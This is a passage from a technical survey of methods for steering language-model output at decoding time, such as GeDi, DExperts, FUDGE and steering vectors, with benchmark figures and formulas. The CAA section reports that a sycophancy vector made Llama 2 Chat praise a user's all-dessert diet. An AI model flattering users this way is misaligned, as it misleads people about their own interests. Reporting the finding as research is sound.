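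Guides trained with the mixed loss classified text more accurately than those trained with only the generative loss, but predicted it less well. This tradeoff is reasonable because the guide never writes the text itself. Training still needs the generative part of the loss, because the method depends on sensible next-token probabilities under each control code.

### Tests on book openings and toxic text

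The main experiments paired the 345-million-weight guide with GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. To test whether tone control would work outside film reviews, Krause and colleagues had every system continue 50 book-chapter openings of at least 150 characters each. Three people rated each continuation on several scales, including positivity from 1 to 5, and judged whether it resembled a film review.

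GPT2-XL scored 3.18 for positivity without guidance and 3.65 with the guide set to positive. Raters thought 2% of the guided continuations resembled film reviews, compared with 61% when the small model used as the guide wrote the continuations itself. Both methods used the same training data and control code, so the difference comes from how GeDi uses the small model's predictions.

Fifty prompts are enough to establish the contrast between 2% and 61%. The gain in positivity is less certain, and at 0.47 on a five-point scale it is also modest. If the ratings varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.2.

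The second main test concerned toxicity, meaning insulting, hateful or threatening text. The guide learned from online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The prompts were likely to provoke aggressive text without being openly toxic themselves. On a scale from 1 to 3, raters gave 100 samples from unguided GPT2-XL an average toxicity of 1.45, and 100 guided samples an average of 1.17. Since the lowest possible score is 1, this is a reduction of about three fifths in measured toxicity. Ratings for linguistic quality did not fall.

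These experiments do not compare GeDi with a plain instruction to be positive or polite. Such an instruction would have been a weak baseline, because GPT2-XL had no instruction tuning. A developer therefore cannot learn from the 2020 results whether GeDi improves on a good prompt for a modern model.

### Speed

GeDi took 0.095 seconds to generate each token with GPT2-XL. PPLM, an earlier method that adjusts the model's hidden states by repeated gradient steps, took 3.116 seconds with the same model, about 33 times as long. A 256-token passage would take about 24 seconds with GeDi and over 13 minutes with PPLM.

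How much faster GeDi is than PPLM depends on the set-up. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) measured 2.84 seconds per text for GeDi and 37.42 for PPLM when controlling sentiment, which makes GeDi about 13 times as fast. When controlling topic, it was less than four times as fast. The study ran PPLM on a smaller version of GPT-2, which would have narrowed the gap.

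The guide adds proportionally less computation as the main model grows. Two passes through a guide with 345 million weights add about 46% to the computation of one pass through GPT2-XL. If a guide with 1 billion weights steered a model with 70 billion, the two passes would add about 3%. But each additional attribute, such as politeness on top of a positive tone, would normally need its own pair of passes.

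### How well the control transfers

The book test is good evidence that a sentiment guide can work outside the domain it was trained on, but it is a favourable case. Although books and film reviews differ in subject and form, they use many of the same words for praise and blame, and people judge positivity in much the same way in both.

Transfer was less reliable for topics. Krause and colleagues trained a guide on news articles about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. Each code combined a topic's name with a true or false marker, so the guide learned to contrast text about sport, for example, with other text. Because the topic is an ordinary word, a developer can replace it with one that was not in the training labels, such as "space". The guide began as a general GPT-2 model, so it already associated some words with space.

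This worked for new topics with short prompts, but control weakened with long ones, probably for two reasons. After a long prompt about gardening, the larger model gives words about space tiny probabilities. A guide that wasn't trained with "space" as a label may also give only slightly different predictions under its true and false codes, which leaves the class probabilities close to one half. Raising $\omega$ would strengthen the control but also magnify the guide's mistakes. At $\omega = 30$, a token with a class probability of 0.55 gets about 400 times the weight of one with 0.45, so the larger model's probabilities, which help keep the text natural, have little influence.

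Even for sentiment, the generated text sometimes read like text from the training domain. When a guide trained with the generative loss alone steered GPT2-XL towards negative text, raters thought 16% of the continuations resembled film reviews. That is far below 61%, but eight times the figure for the positive guide with mixed training.

Such a leak can happen because the cancellation that kept "cinematic" at 1% removes only what the two classes have in common. Suppose reviewers mention "acting" twice as often when they dislike a film. A guide steering towards negative text would then give the word a class probability of two thirds and, with $\omega = 2$, nearly 1.8 times the weight of a neutral word. The guide cannot distinguish "acting" from words that express a negative tone, because both predict the negative class in its training data.

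The same weakness can do more harm in detoxification. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested several methods, including GeDi, by measuring perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Detoxification raised it much more on tweets in African-American English, and on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", than on tweets in white-aligned English. Increasing $\omega$ in GeDi widened the gap.

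Domain shift probably accounts for part of the overall rise in perplexity, since the methods were trained on comments and tested on tweets. The unevenness of the rise is consistent with how GeDi works. If "Muslim" appears three times as often in toxic comments as in harmless ones, its class probability for non-toxic text is 0.25, even in a sentence about a wedding. A neutral word has 0.5. At $\omega = 2$, "Muslim" gets a quarter of the neutral word's weight, and at $\omega = 4$ it gets a sixteenth. Increasing $\omega$ to remove more insults therefore also makes the model less likely to mention the people those insults target.

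A developer can reduce the problem by balancing the training data, for example by including many harmless comments that mention minorities. But the developer has to know which accidental differences to look for, and in a new domain may know no more about them than about the requirements missing from a prompt.

### What GeDi needs in a new domain

GeDi's smaller model must be trained, so a developer in a new domain needs labelled text from both classes. Film reviews are easy to label because reviewers attach ratings to them. A hospital pharmacy would need sets of good and bad answers, and staff qualified to tell them apart.

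The two sets would also have to differ mainly in the quality the pharmacy cares about. If most of the bad answers came from an old system that wrote long paragraphs, the guide could learn to avoid long paragraphs. A sentiment guide trained on film reviews could fail as the fixed offset on "dull" did, by suppressing words such as "fatal" that a warning may need.

Token-by-token control does not suit some standards, such as whether a drug dose is correct. A small model can recognise tone and politeness without much knowledge of the subject because they depend on word choice. But choosing between 5 and 50 milligrams requires knowledge of the drug and the patient, which GeDi's guide may lack because it is much smaller than the model it corrects.

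Later tests suggest that GeDi works well on the attributes it was designed for and less well on others. Lorandi and Belz found that, on four other sets of prompts, it produced the intended sentiment in 91% of texts and the intended topic in 84%, though it ranked near the bottom for fluency. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) used GeDi to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards one of three reading levels and got only 39% accuracy, where guessing would give about 33%.

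GeDi changes token probabilities at every step, so the larger model usually has to be open-weight. Memory is less of an obstacle. Lorandi and Belz list about 1.5 gigabytes for a GeDi sentiment guide, compared with 6.4 gigabytes for GPT2-XL.

The two models must also share a tokenizer, because GeDi multiplies the larger model's probability for each token by a class probability for the same token. CTRL, for instance, cannot directly guide GPT2-XL because CTRL's vocabulary has roughly 250,000 tokens and GPT-2's has about 50,000. A guide built on GPT-2 does not work with Llama 3 either. A developer who moves to a new family of models can keep the labelled examples but must retrain the guide.

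## Other decoding-time methods and how they compare with prompts

GeDi belongs to a family of methods that multiply the main model's token probabilities by a score and rescale the result:

$$P'(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; s(x_{\le t})^{\alpha}.$$

The score $s$ is high for tokens that suit the developer's requirement, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of control. GeDi computes the score with a class-conditional language model. Other methods use a classifier, a pair of opposed models, a search through possible continuations, a model of human preferences or a formal grammar. Researchers first tested the best-known of these methods on GPT-2, so those results, like GeDi's, could not show whether guidance works better than a plain instruction to a modern model.

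### FUDGE: predicting how a text will end

A word can lead towards a requirement without meeting it. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, therefore trained a classifier to judge an unfinished text by its likely ending. If $a$ is the desired attribute, such as formality, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(a \mid x_{\le t}).$$

The main model supplies the first factor and the classifier supplies the second. The classifier is trained on every prefix of each labelled text, and each prefix carries the label of the whole text. A formal letter of 200 tokens becomes 200 examples of formal text, the first of which may contain only "Dear". During generation, the classifier scores the 200 most likely next tokens and the program ignores the rest.

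In one test, FUDGE steered GPT-2 towards a topic defined by a list of words. For the topic of space, GPT-2 wrote about "a mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. Only "Earth" was on the list, but writing "ship" first made "Earth" more likely to follow. Raters judged about three quarters of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 49% for a method that added a fixed offset to the scores of the listed words. That method also often made the model repeat those words.

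FUDGE cannot guarantee the attribute, because the classifier can be wrong. When Yang and Klein asked for the second line of a rhyming couplet in a set metre, FUDGE followed all the rules 44% of the time, while GPT-2 without guidance never did.

### DExperts: one model against another

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small language models instead of a classifier. They fine-tuned an expert on text with the desired quality and an anti-expert on text with the opposite quality. All three models read the same text at each step, and the program combines their logits:

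$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-}), \qquad\text{or}\qquad P' \;\propto\; P \left(\frac{P^{+}}{P^{-}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If the expert and anti-expert find a word equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the word's weight does not change. The table applies the formula to the four words from the GeDi example, using the guide's probabilities under its positive and negative codes as $P^+$ and $P^-$:

| Next word | $P^+/P^-$ | No guidance | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
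|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 6 | 10% | 45% | 84% |
| dreadful | 1/6 | 20% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| cinematic | 1 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| long | 1 | 69% | 52% | 16% |

GeDi gave "wonderful" a probability of only 29% with its exponent set to 2. Its class probability is one half for a neutral word and at most 1, so squaring it gives any word at most four times the weight of a neutral one. The DExperts ratio has no upper limit. Liu and colleagues therefore first discard tokens with low probability under the main model, which keeps an odd word from being chosen on its ratio alone.

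The DExperts paper compared several methods on GPT-2 Large, with 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless web prompts. Without guidance, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 52%. GeDi reduced it to 22% and DExperts to 13%. DExperts also produced more natural text than GeDi, with a perplexity of 32 against 60, though unguided GPT-2 had the lowest at 25. The toxicity figures come from an automatic classifier. Human raters saw a smaller effect, picking DExperts as the less toxic of a pair only 10% more often than they picked unguided GPT-2.

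DExperts can work with little data. Models trained for three minutes on one graphics card, using about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of harmless text, reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Liu and colleagues also steered the smallest GPT-3 model through OpenAI's interface, which in 2021 returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

### NeuroLogic: looking ahead for required words

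Some requirements are about particular words, and these need no trained guide. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding*, built a search that keeps several partial texts, extends each by one token and retains the best. Simplified slightly, the score of a partial text is

$$\log P(x_{\le t}) \;+\; \lambda_1 \max_{w} \frac{|\hat w|}{|w|} \;+\; \lambda_2 \max_{w} \log P\big(w \text{ appears in the next } \ell \text{ tokens}\big),$$

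where $w$ ranges over the required phrases still missing and $\hat w$ is the part of a phrase already written. To estimate the last term, the program lets the model write a few tokens ahead. If the text must mention snow, for example, the search may choose "winter" over the more probable "summer", because "snow" is then more likely to follow.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a task that asks for one sensible sentence containing several given words. GPT-2 with look-ahead, without fine-tuning, included 97.1% of the words, and raters gave its sentences 2.70 on a three-point scale. That was higher than the same search without look-ahead (2.50) and the best version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task (2.60).

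A word list controls only which words appear. A hospital could force "weekly" into every answer about methotrexate, but "do not take it weekly" would satisfy the rule.

### Guidance from a reward model

Recent methods often take their score from a reward model, which reads a response and returns a number that is higher for responses people tend to prefer. Reward models usually learn from complete responses, so they can be unreliable on half a sentence. ARGS, a method from 2024, uses them on unfinished text anyway. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, instead trained a value model $V$, which predicts from an unfinished text how much reward the finished one will earn. The program then samples from

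$$P'(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; e^{\beta V(x_{\le t})}.$$

If $V$ were the log probability that the text will end up formal, and $\beta$ were 1, this would be FUDGE's formula.

Hu and colleagues steered two small models without instruction tuning and scored the answers with a separate reward model. The scores have no natural scale, but higher is better:

| Model and test | No guidance | ARGS | Value model |
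|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | −3.51 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general requests | 1.81 | −9.57 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −17.34 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general requests | −17.96 | −18.05 | −8.52 |

The reward model that scored these answers comes from the same series as the one that supplied the training rewards, so the two may make the same errors. Hu and colleagues repeated some later comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge and found similar trends.

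They also found that the program doesn't have to steer every token. It can measure how evenly the main model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and use the value model only when the main model is uncertain. Results were usually best when the program steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, the untuned Qwen3 models matched the official instruction-tuned versions on most tests.

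*The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) reports a similarly large gain. Reward-guided decoding raised the untuned Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 8.8 to 44.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow general requests. Guidance can therefore replace a good deal of instruction tuning. But most developers start from an instruction-tuned model and need to know what guidance adds to it.

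### ConGenBench: guidance against a plain instruction

In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) compared guided decoding with prompting, which earlier work had not done. They tested nine baselines and methods on part of ConGenBench, a collection of tasks they assembled. The four guided decoding methods were FUDGE, DExperts, NeuroLogic and Air (a variant of DExperts); they did not test GeDi. The others included a plain instruction, an instruction with two worked examples, and answers written by Ashok.

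The plain instructions were as simple as "Continue the text. Make the output nontoxic", and nobody refined them. For most tasks, each method continued 50 openings, and three people rated every result from 1 to 10. These are the average ratings for how well Mistral-7B-Instruct met each requirement:

| Requirement | Plain instruction | With two examples | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
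| Non-toxic | 7.86 | 7.72 | 7.35 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| Positive | 8.11 | 7.69 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 8.04 |
| About world news | 7.89 | 7.72 | 7.14 | 7.21 | 7.84 |
| Sensationalist | 7.20 | 7.04 | 7.18 | 6.93 | 7.24 |
| Exciting | 7.53 | 7.55 | 6.97 | 7.03 | 7.44 |

The plain instruction beat both guided methods in every row and came close to the person or did better. Most of the gaps were around half a point. On sensationalism, FUDGE was almost level with the instruction and ahead of the prompt with examples. Fluency ratings were similar, with the instruction slightly ahead.

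Instruction tuning made prompts effective but did not improve FUDGE's classifier-guided decoding, which scored 7.38 for non-toxicity on the untuned version of Mistral and 7.35 on the instruction-tuned one.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Ashok chose the settings for the guided methods by rating five sample outputs per option, all on the sentiment task, so better tuning might have narrowed the gaps. Also, Lu and colleagues designed NeuroLogic for tasks that require particular words, but none of the tasks here did, and the version tested used look-ahead to score style or length instead.

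Prompts did less well on structure, which a program checked by counting. These are the success rates for Mistral-7B-Instruct on one set of web openings:

| Requirement | Plain instruction | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 words | 72% | 5% |
| Exactly 5 words | 12% | 3% |
| Exactly 10 words | 14% | 9% |
| Exactly one sentence | 88% | 50% |
| Exactly two sentences | 92% | 100% |
| Exactly three sentences | 88% | 96% |

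People can do these tasks almost perfectly, and prompts did much worse than people on exact word counts. NeuroLogic beat the instruction only when the text had to contain two or three sentences. On all five sets of openings, both methods scored 0% at writing exactly one noun or exactly two verbs, and 100% at avoiding pronouns. One of those sets consists of everyday stories, which are hard to continue without "he" or "she". A fault in the software that identifies parts of speech could explain these scores, so they deserve little weight.

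Guidance was also slow. When the task was to write ironic stories, FUDGE took 14 hours to write five, and NeuroLogic had not finished one after 24 hours. Yang and Klein's own tests of FUDGE took no more than 15 minutes each, but their classifiers were much smaller.

### Later comparisons

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reached a similar result for truthfulness. The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. One of the methods, DoLA, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the final layer. Its inventors had reported gains of 12 to 17 points on LLaMA models from 2023. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best of the seven versions Sun tried scored one point below ordinary decoding. A trained adapter that adjusts the logits lost two points, a difference small enough to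 be due to chance.

Prompting the same model to reason before answering raised its score by 12 points on 200 of the questions. That figure comes from a single LLM judge, and Sun could not have the answers scored again because they no longer exist. The choice of judge can change whether a prompt appears to help or hurt. When the model was prompted to criticise and revise its answers, its score rose by 3.1 points with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and fell by 3.9 with GPT-6 Astra, although both judged the same text.

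Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, got a better result from guidance by adding it to a prompt instead of replacing the prompt. Their guide is a small network attached to the frozen main model. It reads the system prompt separately from the rest of the text and scores the ten most likely next tokens by how well each complies with that prompt. One trained guide can therefore serve many system prompts. Kim and colleagues trained it on about 65,000 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair followed the system prompt better.

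They then tested it, without further training, on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey exact instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model obeyed every instruction. GenARM is an earlier reward-guided method, which Kim and colleagues trained on the same pairs:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 31.5 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
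| Prompt with its instructions marked by asterisks | 28.4 | 62.3 | 66.6 |
| Prompt and GenARM | 41.0 | 63.1 | 71.4 |
| Prompt and SyRuP | 41.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |

This shows that adding guidance can help when a small model follows an instruction poorly. It does not contradict ConGenBench, which tested guidance as an alternative to an instruction. Part of SyRuP's gain comes from a second signal, the difference that the system prompt makes to the model's own predictions. On another test, which scored Qwen2.5-1.5B on a scale of 1 to 5, the trained guide alone reached 3.43, while marking the system prompt with asterisks reached 3.56. Combining the guide with the second signal reached 3.95, but generation took more than twice as long.

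Kim and colleagues compared SyRuP only with simple changes to the prompt, such as asterisks, quotation marks and worked examples. An automatic search for a better prompt might have closed some of the gap between prompting and SyRuP. Their main tests also used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and stronger models follow prompts more reliably, which leaves fewer errors for guided decoding to correct.

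### When the guide comes from another domain

A guide is trained on whatever labelled text is available, which is often unlike the text it will steer. Liu and colleagues trained their sentiment models on about 8,000 film reviews, then used them to steer continuations of ordinary web text. On neutral openings, DExperts raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 94%, but the classifier that judged them was trained on the same collection of film reviews, so it could have made the same mistakes as the guide. When the positive expert generated text by itself, it tended to write about films whatever the subject, as GeDi's guide did.

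FUDGE was less effective at controlling formality. Yang and Klein trained a classifier on formal and informal writing about entertainment and music, and used it to guide translations of Spanish conversations. According to a second classifier, trained on text about family and relationships, the average probability that a translation was formal rose from 0.45 without guidance to 0.51 with it. Many of the changes only corrected punctuation or capitalization, which are signs of formality in almost any written text but a small part of what makes speech formal.

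Ashok and Póczos argue that a shift of this kind affects nearly all guiding classifiers. The proportions can differ too. Less than 15% of the comments in the usual training set for toxicity are toxic, while a model in a hostile setting may meet far more. Their remedy is to build the training set from the model's own outputs:

1. Collect prompts from the domain where the model will work. They used up to 10,000 per task.
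2. Have the model continue each prompt several times.
3. Ask a second model whether each continuation meets the requirement. They used GPT-3.5, with a one-line question and two labelled examples.
4. Train a classifier on these labels and use it to guide the first model.

The classifier then learns from the right kind of text, and nobody has to label thousands of examples by hand. But in step 3, someone still has to describe the requirement in words. For excitement, GPT-3.5 was asked "is the text exciting as opposed to boring?", which adds little to the instruction "Make the output exciting". If a pharmacy's developer doesn't mention kidney function when asking the second model whether an answer is safe, the labels can miss the same cases as a prompt that doesn't mention it. The classifier then learns these errors and any others the second model makes.

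Having pharmacists label the outputs would remove the need for a written rule but bring back the cost of expert labour. Some domain shift would also return whenever the hospital replaced the main model, because the new model's answers would differ from those in the training set.

Ashok and Póczos used this remedy to train the classifiers for their own style tests, so FUDGE's classifier was trained on the right domain. FUDGE still did worse than a plain instruction. Poor labels or weak tuning may have contributed, but a mismatch between film reviews and web text cannot be the reason.

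### Adjustable strength

Guided decoding lets the developer set the strength of control with a number. A prompt can ask for a "slightly" or "very" cheerful answer, but those words don't specify how much the output should change. Liu and colleagues varied this number, $\alpha$, from −3.4 to 3.4 in DExperts, and the text shifted smoothly from negative to positive. The text became less natural towards both ends, so a developer could choose how much fluency to give up for stronger sentiment.

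Increasing the strength of these methods does not always give more control. When Hu and colleagues steered every token, raising $\beta$ made two Qwen3 models worse at general requests. They could use higher strengths when they steered only the uncertain tokens. Kim and colleagues likewise found that SyRuP did best with a moderate weight on its trained guide. Finding the right value, like finding a good prompt, takes test examples and a way to score them.

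Developers can also combine guides. For couplets, Yang and Klein added the log probabilities from separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. This treats the requirements as independent, which would be a poor assumption for requirements such as "be concise" and "include every warning".

### Guaranteed form, without guaranteed content

Grammar-constrained decoding offers something that no prompt can, which is certainty that the output will not break a format. A grammar here is a formal definition of every permitted text, such as all records with a given set of fields. At each step, the program finds the set $\mathcal{M}$ of tokens that still leave a valid text possible, and gives every other token zero probability. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, write this as

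$$P_G(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbb{I}[x_t \in \mathcal{M}]}{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{M}} P(v \mid x_{<t})},$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the token is in the set and 0 otherwise. The companies' structured outputs work in this way. The guarantee has a gap, because a text can stay valid at every step and still reach its length limit before it is complete, as Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, point out.

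The rule can also make a model generate text it would not otherwise generate. Suppose a grammar permits only "real disaster" and "major success" as descriptions of a popular concert, though the model's most likely first word is "great". The model gives "real" a probability of 2% and "major" 1%, so "real" has 67% after rescaling. The 2% came from continuations like "real triumph". The model gives "disaster" only a 1% chance of following "real", while "success" has a 60% chance of following "major". But once "real" is chosen, the grammar permits only "disaster".

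The model assigns the full phrase "major success" 30 times the probability of "real disaster" ($0.01 \times 0.6$ against $0.02 \times 0.01$). But token-by-token masking produces "real disaster" two times in three, because the program checks whether a valid ending exists, but not its probability under the model.

Tuccio and colleagues reduced the problem by training Llama models to prefer good outputs among the valid ones, which raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over taking the most likely valid token. This method requires training added weights with gradients, so it loses some of the convenience of inference-time control.

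Constraints help most when a model often gets the format wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function such as a database search. Constraining output to a schema raised the share of correctly formatted calls from Qwen3-8B by 15.5 percentage points, but raised the share of correct calls by only 5.5. The schema made no difference for the Llama and Mistral models, which already formatted every call correctly.

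A strict format can even lower accuracy. *ExtractBench* (2026) compared the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with putting the schema in the prompt, for extracting information from documents. Each company's mode rejected some schemas and was sometimes less accurate than prompting on those it accepted. This may be because a prompted model can skip a difficult field and still get the rest right, while a constrained model has to follow the whole structure.

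In the hospital, a schema could require the assistant to fill in a kidney function field before the dose field. The assistant could no longer omit kidney function, but it could still invent a value. Unless the schema also allowed "unknown", the assistant might have to invent one to complete the record.

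## How latent steering changes a model's hidden states

Latent steering changes hidden states partway through the model, so the later layers process the altered states together with the rest of the text. Steering towards weddings can therefore make "guests" more likely in one sentence and "dress" in another, although nobody has listed either word.

### PPLM: new gradients for every token

PPLM, or Plug and Play Language Model, the method that Krause and colleagues timed against GeDi, calculates a fresh change for each token. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, combined a GPT-2 model of 345 million weights with a small attribute model, which scores how well a text fits a requirement. The attribute model could be a classifier with about a thousand weights per attribute, or just a list of topic words $w_1, \dots, w_k$. With a list, the score is the log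 of the total probability that the language model gives those words as the next token:

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(w_i).$$

PPLM raises this score by altering the model's record of the text so far. To avoid repeating work, a language model stores the attention keys and values it has computed for earlier tokens. Call this store $H$. PPLM adds a change $\Delta H$, which starts at zero and grows by

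$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \eta\, \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}.$$

The gradient points in the direction that raises the score fastest, $\eta$ is the step size, and the denominator limits the effect of very large gradients. For each token, the program takes 3 to 10 such steps, runs the model with the altered store, and samples the token.

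Gradient steps alone would soon produce nonsense that scores well. PPLM therefore penalises changes that move the next-token probabilities far from the original ones. It also samples from a blend of the altered and original probabilities, so a word that is very unlikely under GPT-2 stays fairly unlikely.

Changing the stored values affected more than the listed words. In one text steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first listed word in the text. Raters judged 47% of the steered texts to be on topic, compared with 11% for GPT-2 alone and 36% for a method that raised the listed words' probabilities directly.

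Dathathri and colleagues also trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews and used it to steer texts with openings such as "The potato". The share of texts with the intended sentiment rose from 19% to 40%, so the classifier's gradients were useful outside film reviews. But fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale, and the test used only 15 openings.

PPLM is much slower than GeDi because each step needs a forward pass through the model and a backward pass to compute the gradient. PPLM has to repeat these passes for every new text.

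### One vector, computed in advance

Later methods compute a steering vector $v$ once and reuse it, scaling it by $\alpha$ and adding it to the hidden state $h$, so that $h' = h + \alpha v$. The addition takes very little compute. In Llama 3.1 70B, it takes 8,192 additions per token at each steered layer, while the model itself needs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations per token. Finding a vector that has the intended effect is the hard part.

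The cheapest way is to compare two prompts. Turner and colleagues introduced this method, called Activation Addition or ActAdd, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). To steer towards affection, a program does the following:

1. It pads the prompts "Love" and "Hate" to the same number of tokens.
2. It runs the model on each prompt and records the hidden states at a chosen layer.
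3. It subtracts the "Hate" states from the "Love" states.
4. It multiplies the difference by the steering strength, adds it to the hidden states at the start of the user's prompt, and lets the model continue.

In one example from the expanded 2025 version of the paper, a model given "I hate you because" continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector can also be made from whole instructions instead of single words. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made one from a safety prompt. They took the hidden state for the prompt followed by a blank and subtracted the hidden state for a blank input alone.

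A single pair is a noisy source. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in how often people use them and which phrases they appear in, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced the noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Their method, CAA, uses multiple-choice questions. One asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question $q_i$, but one ends with the letter $c_i^+$ that shows the target behaviour and the other with the opposite letter $c_i^-$. The steering vector is

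$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h(q_i, c_i^{+}) - h(q_i, c_i^{-})\Big),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the answer letter.

The wording of the question cancels within each pair, but the difference between the answer letters remains. If the target behaviour were always option A, the vector would partly represent "A rather than B". Varying which letter goes with the behaviour lets that difference average out across pairs.

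Panickssery and colleagues made a sycophancy vector this way for Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on a prompt in which a user proposed eating only dessert. Adding the vector produced a reply praising this as a great idea, while subtracting it produced an explanation that desserts are high in sugar and fat. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics card.

The examples don't have to come in pairs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, call the unpaired version DiffMean:

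$$v = \frac{1}{|H^{+}|}\sum_{h \in H^{+}} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^{-}|}\sum_{h \in H^{-}} h.$$

Here $H^+$ contains hidden states from texts with the concept and $H^-$ those from texts without it. The average of paired differences equals the difference between the two averages, so CAA and DiffMean use the same arithmetic on different data.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues used 72 positive and 72 negative texts. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts by working the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers, and the model they planned to steer wrote the negative ones. Each text cost less than $0.00006, so the full set for a concept cost less than a cent.

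Somebody has to name the concept before a language model can write examples of it, as with a classifier trained on a model's own outputs. Experts can instead sort real answers by hand, and they may not need many. When Wang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B away from harmful text, four examples were enough to help, and results stopped improving after about 128. A subtler standard than harmfulness could need more.

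Controlled examples can also work better than realistic ones. In 2026, researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often got stuck repeating itself, better at mathematics. Astra wrote short synthetic pairs of texts with and without repetition, computed a direction from them, and used it to edit the small model's weights. These pairs worked substantially better than Qwen's own outputs. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to pushing hidden states along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current hidden state. Because Astra stored the push in the weights, this is not inference-time control, but the calculation is nearly the same.

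### Vectors from autoencoders, neurons and training

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks hidden states into a large number of features, most of them inactive on any given token. It computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $a$ lists how active each feature is, $\sigma$ sets low values to zero, and $\hat h$ is a reconstruction of $h$. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features. Each feature $j$ has its own direction $d_j$ in $W_{\text{dec}}$, and a developer can use that direction as the steering vector. An alternative called clamping holds the feature at a chosen level $c$:

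$$h' = h + (c - a_j)\, d_j.$$

Clamping pushes less when the feature is already active, whereas plain addition pushes equally hard every time.

Training the autoencoder takes a lot of text but no labels, and trained ones can be downloaded for some open-weight models. Developers must then find the right feature among thousands. Language models write short descriptions of the features, but Wu and colleagues warn that these often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. For example, a pharmacy might easily find a feature for kidneys but be unable to find one for answers that should have asked about the patient's kidneys.

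Labelled examples can help with the search. Wang and colleagues ran safe and unsafe answers through an autoencoder, kept only the features that were both stronger and more often active in the safe answers, and converted those features back into a single vector. This selection is meant to remove accidental differences that a plain average would keep.

The model's weights also contain candidate steering vectors. Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds one fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by how active the neuron is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons based on the text that activated them and their contribution to the output. In open-weight models, the selected neurons' vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, without labels or further training.

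The methods so far look for a direction that represents a concept and rely on it to change the output. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains the vector for its effect. It measures how active a vector $w$ is on token $i$ as $a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$, which is the dot product with negative values set to zero. During training, it adds $w$ to every hidden state, multiplied by the average of the $k$ highest activities in the text. Gradient training then adjusts $w$, with the main model frozen, to reduce

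$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P_w(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top-}k} |a_i|.$$

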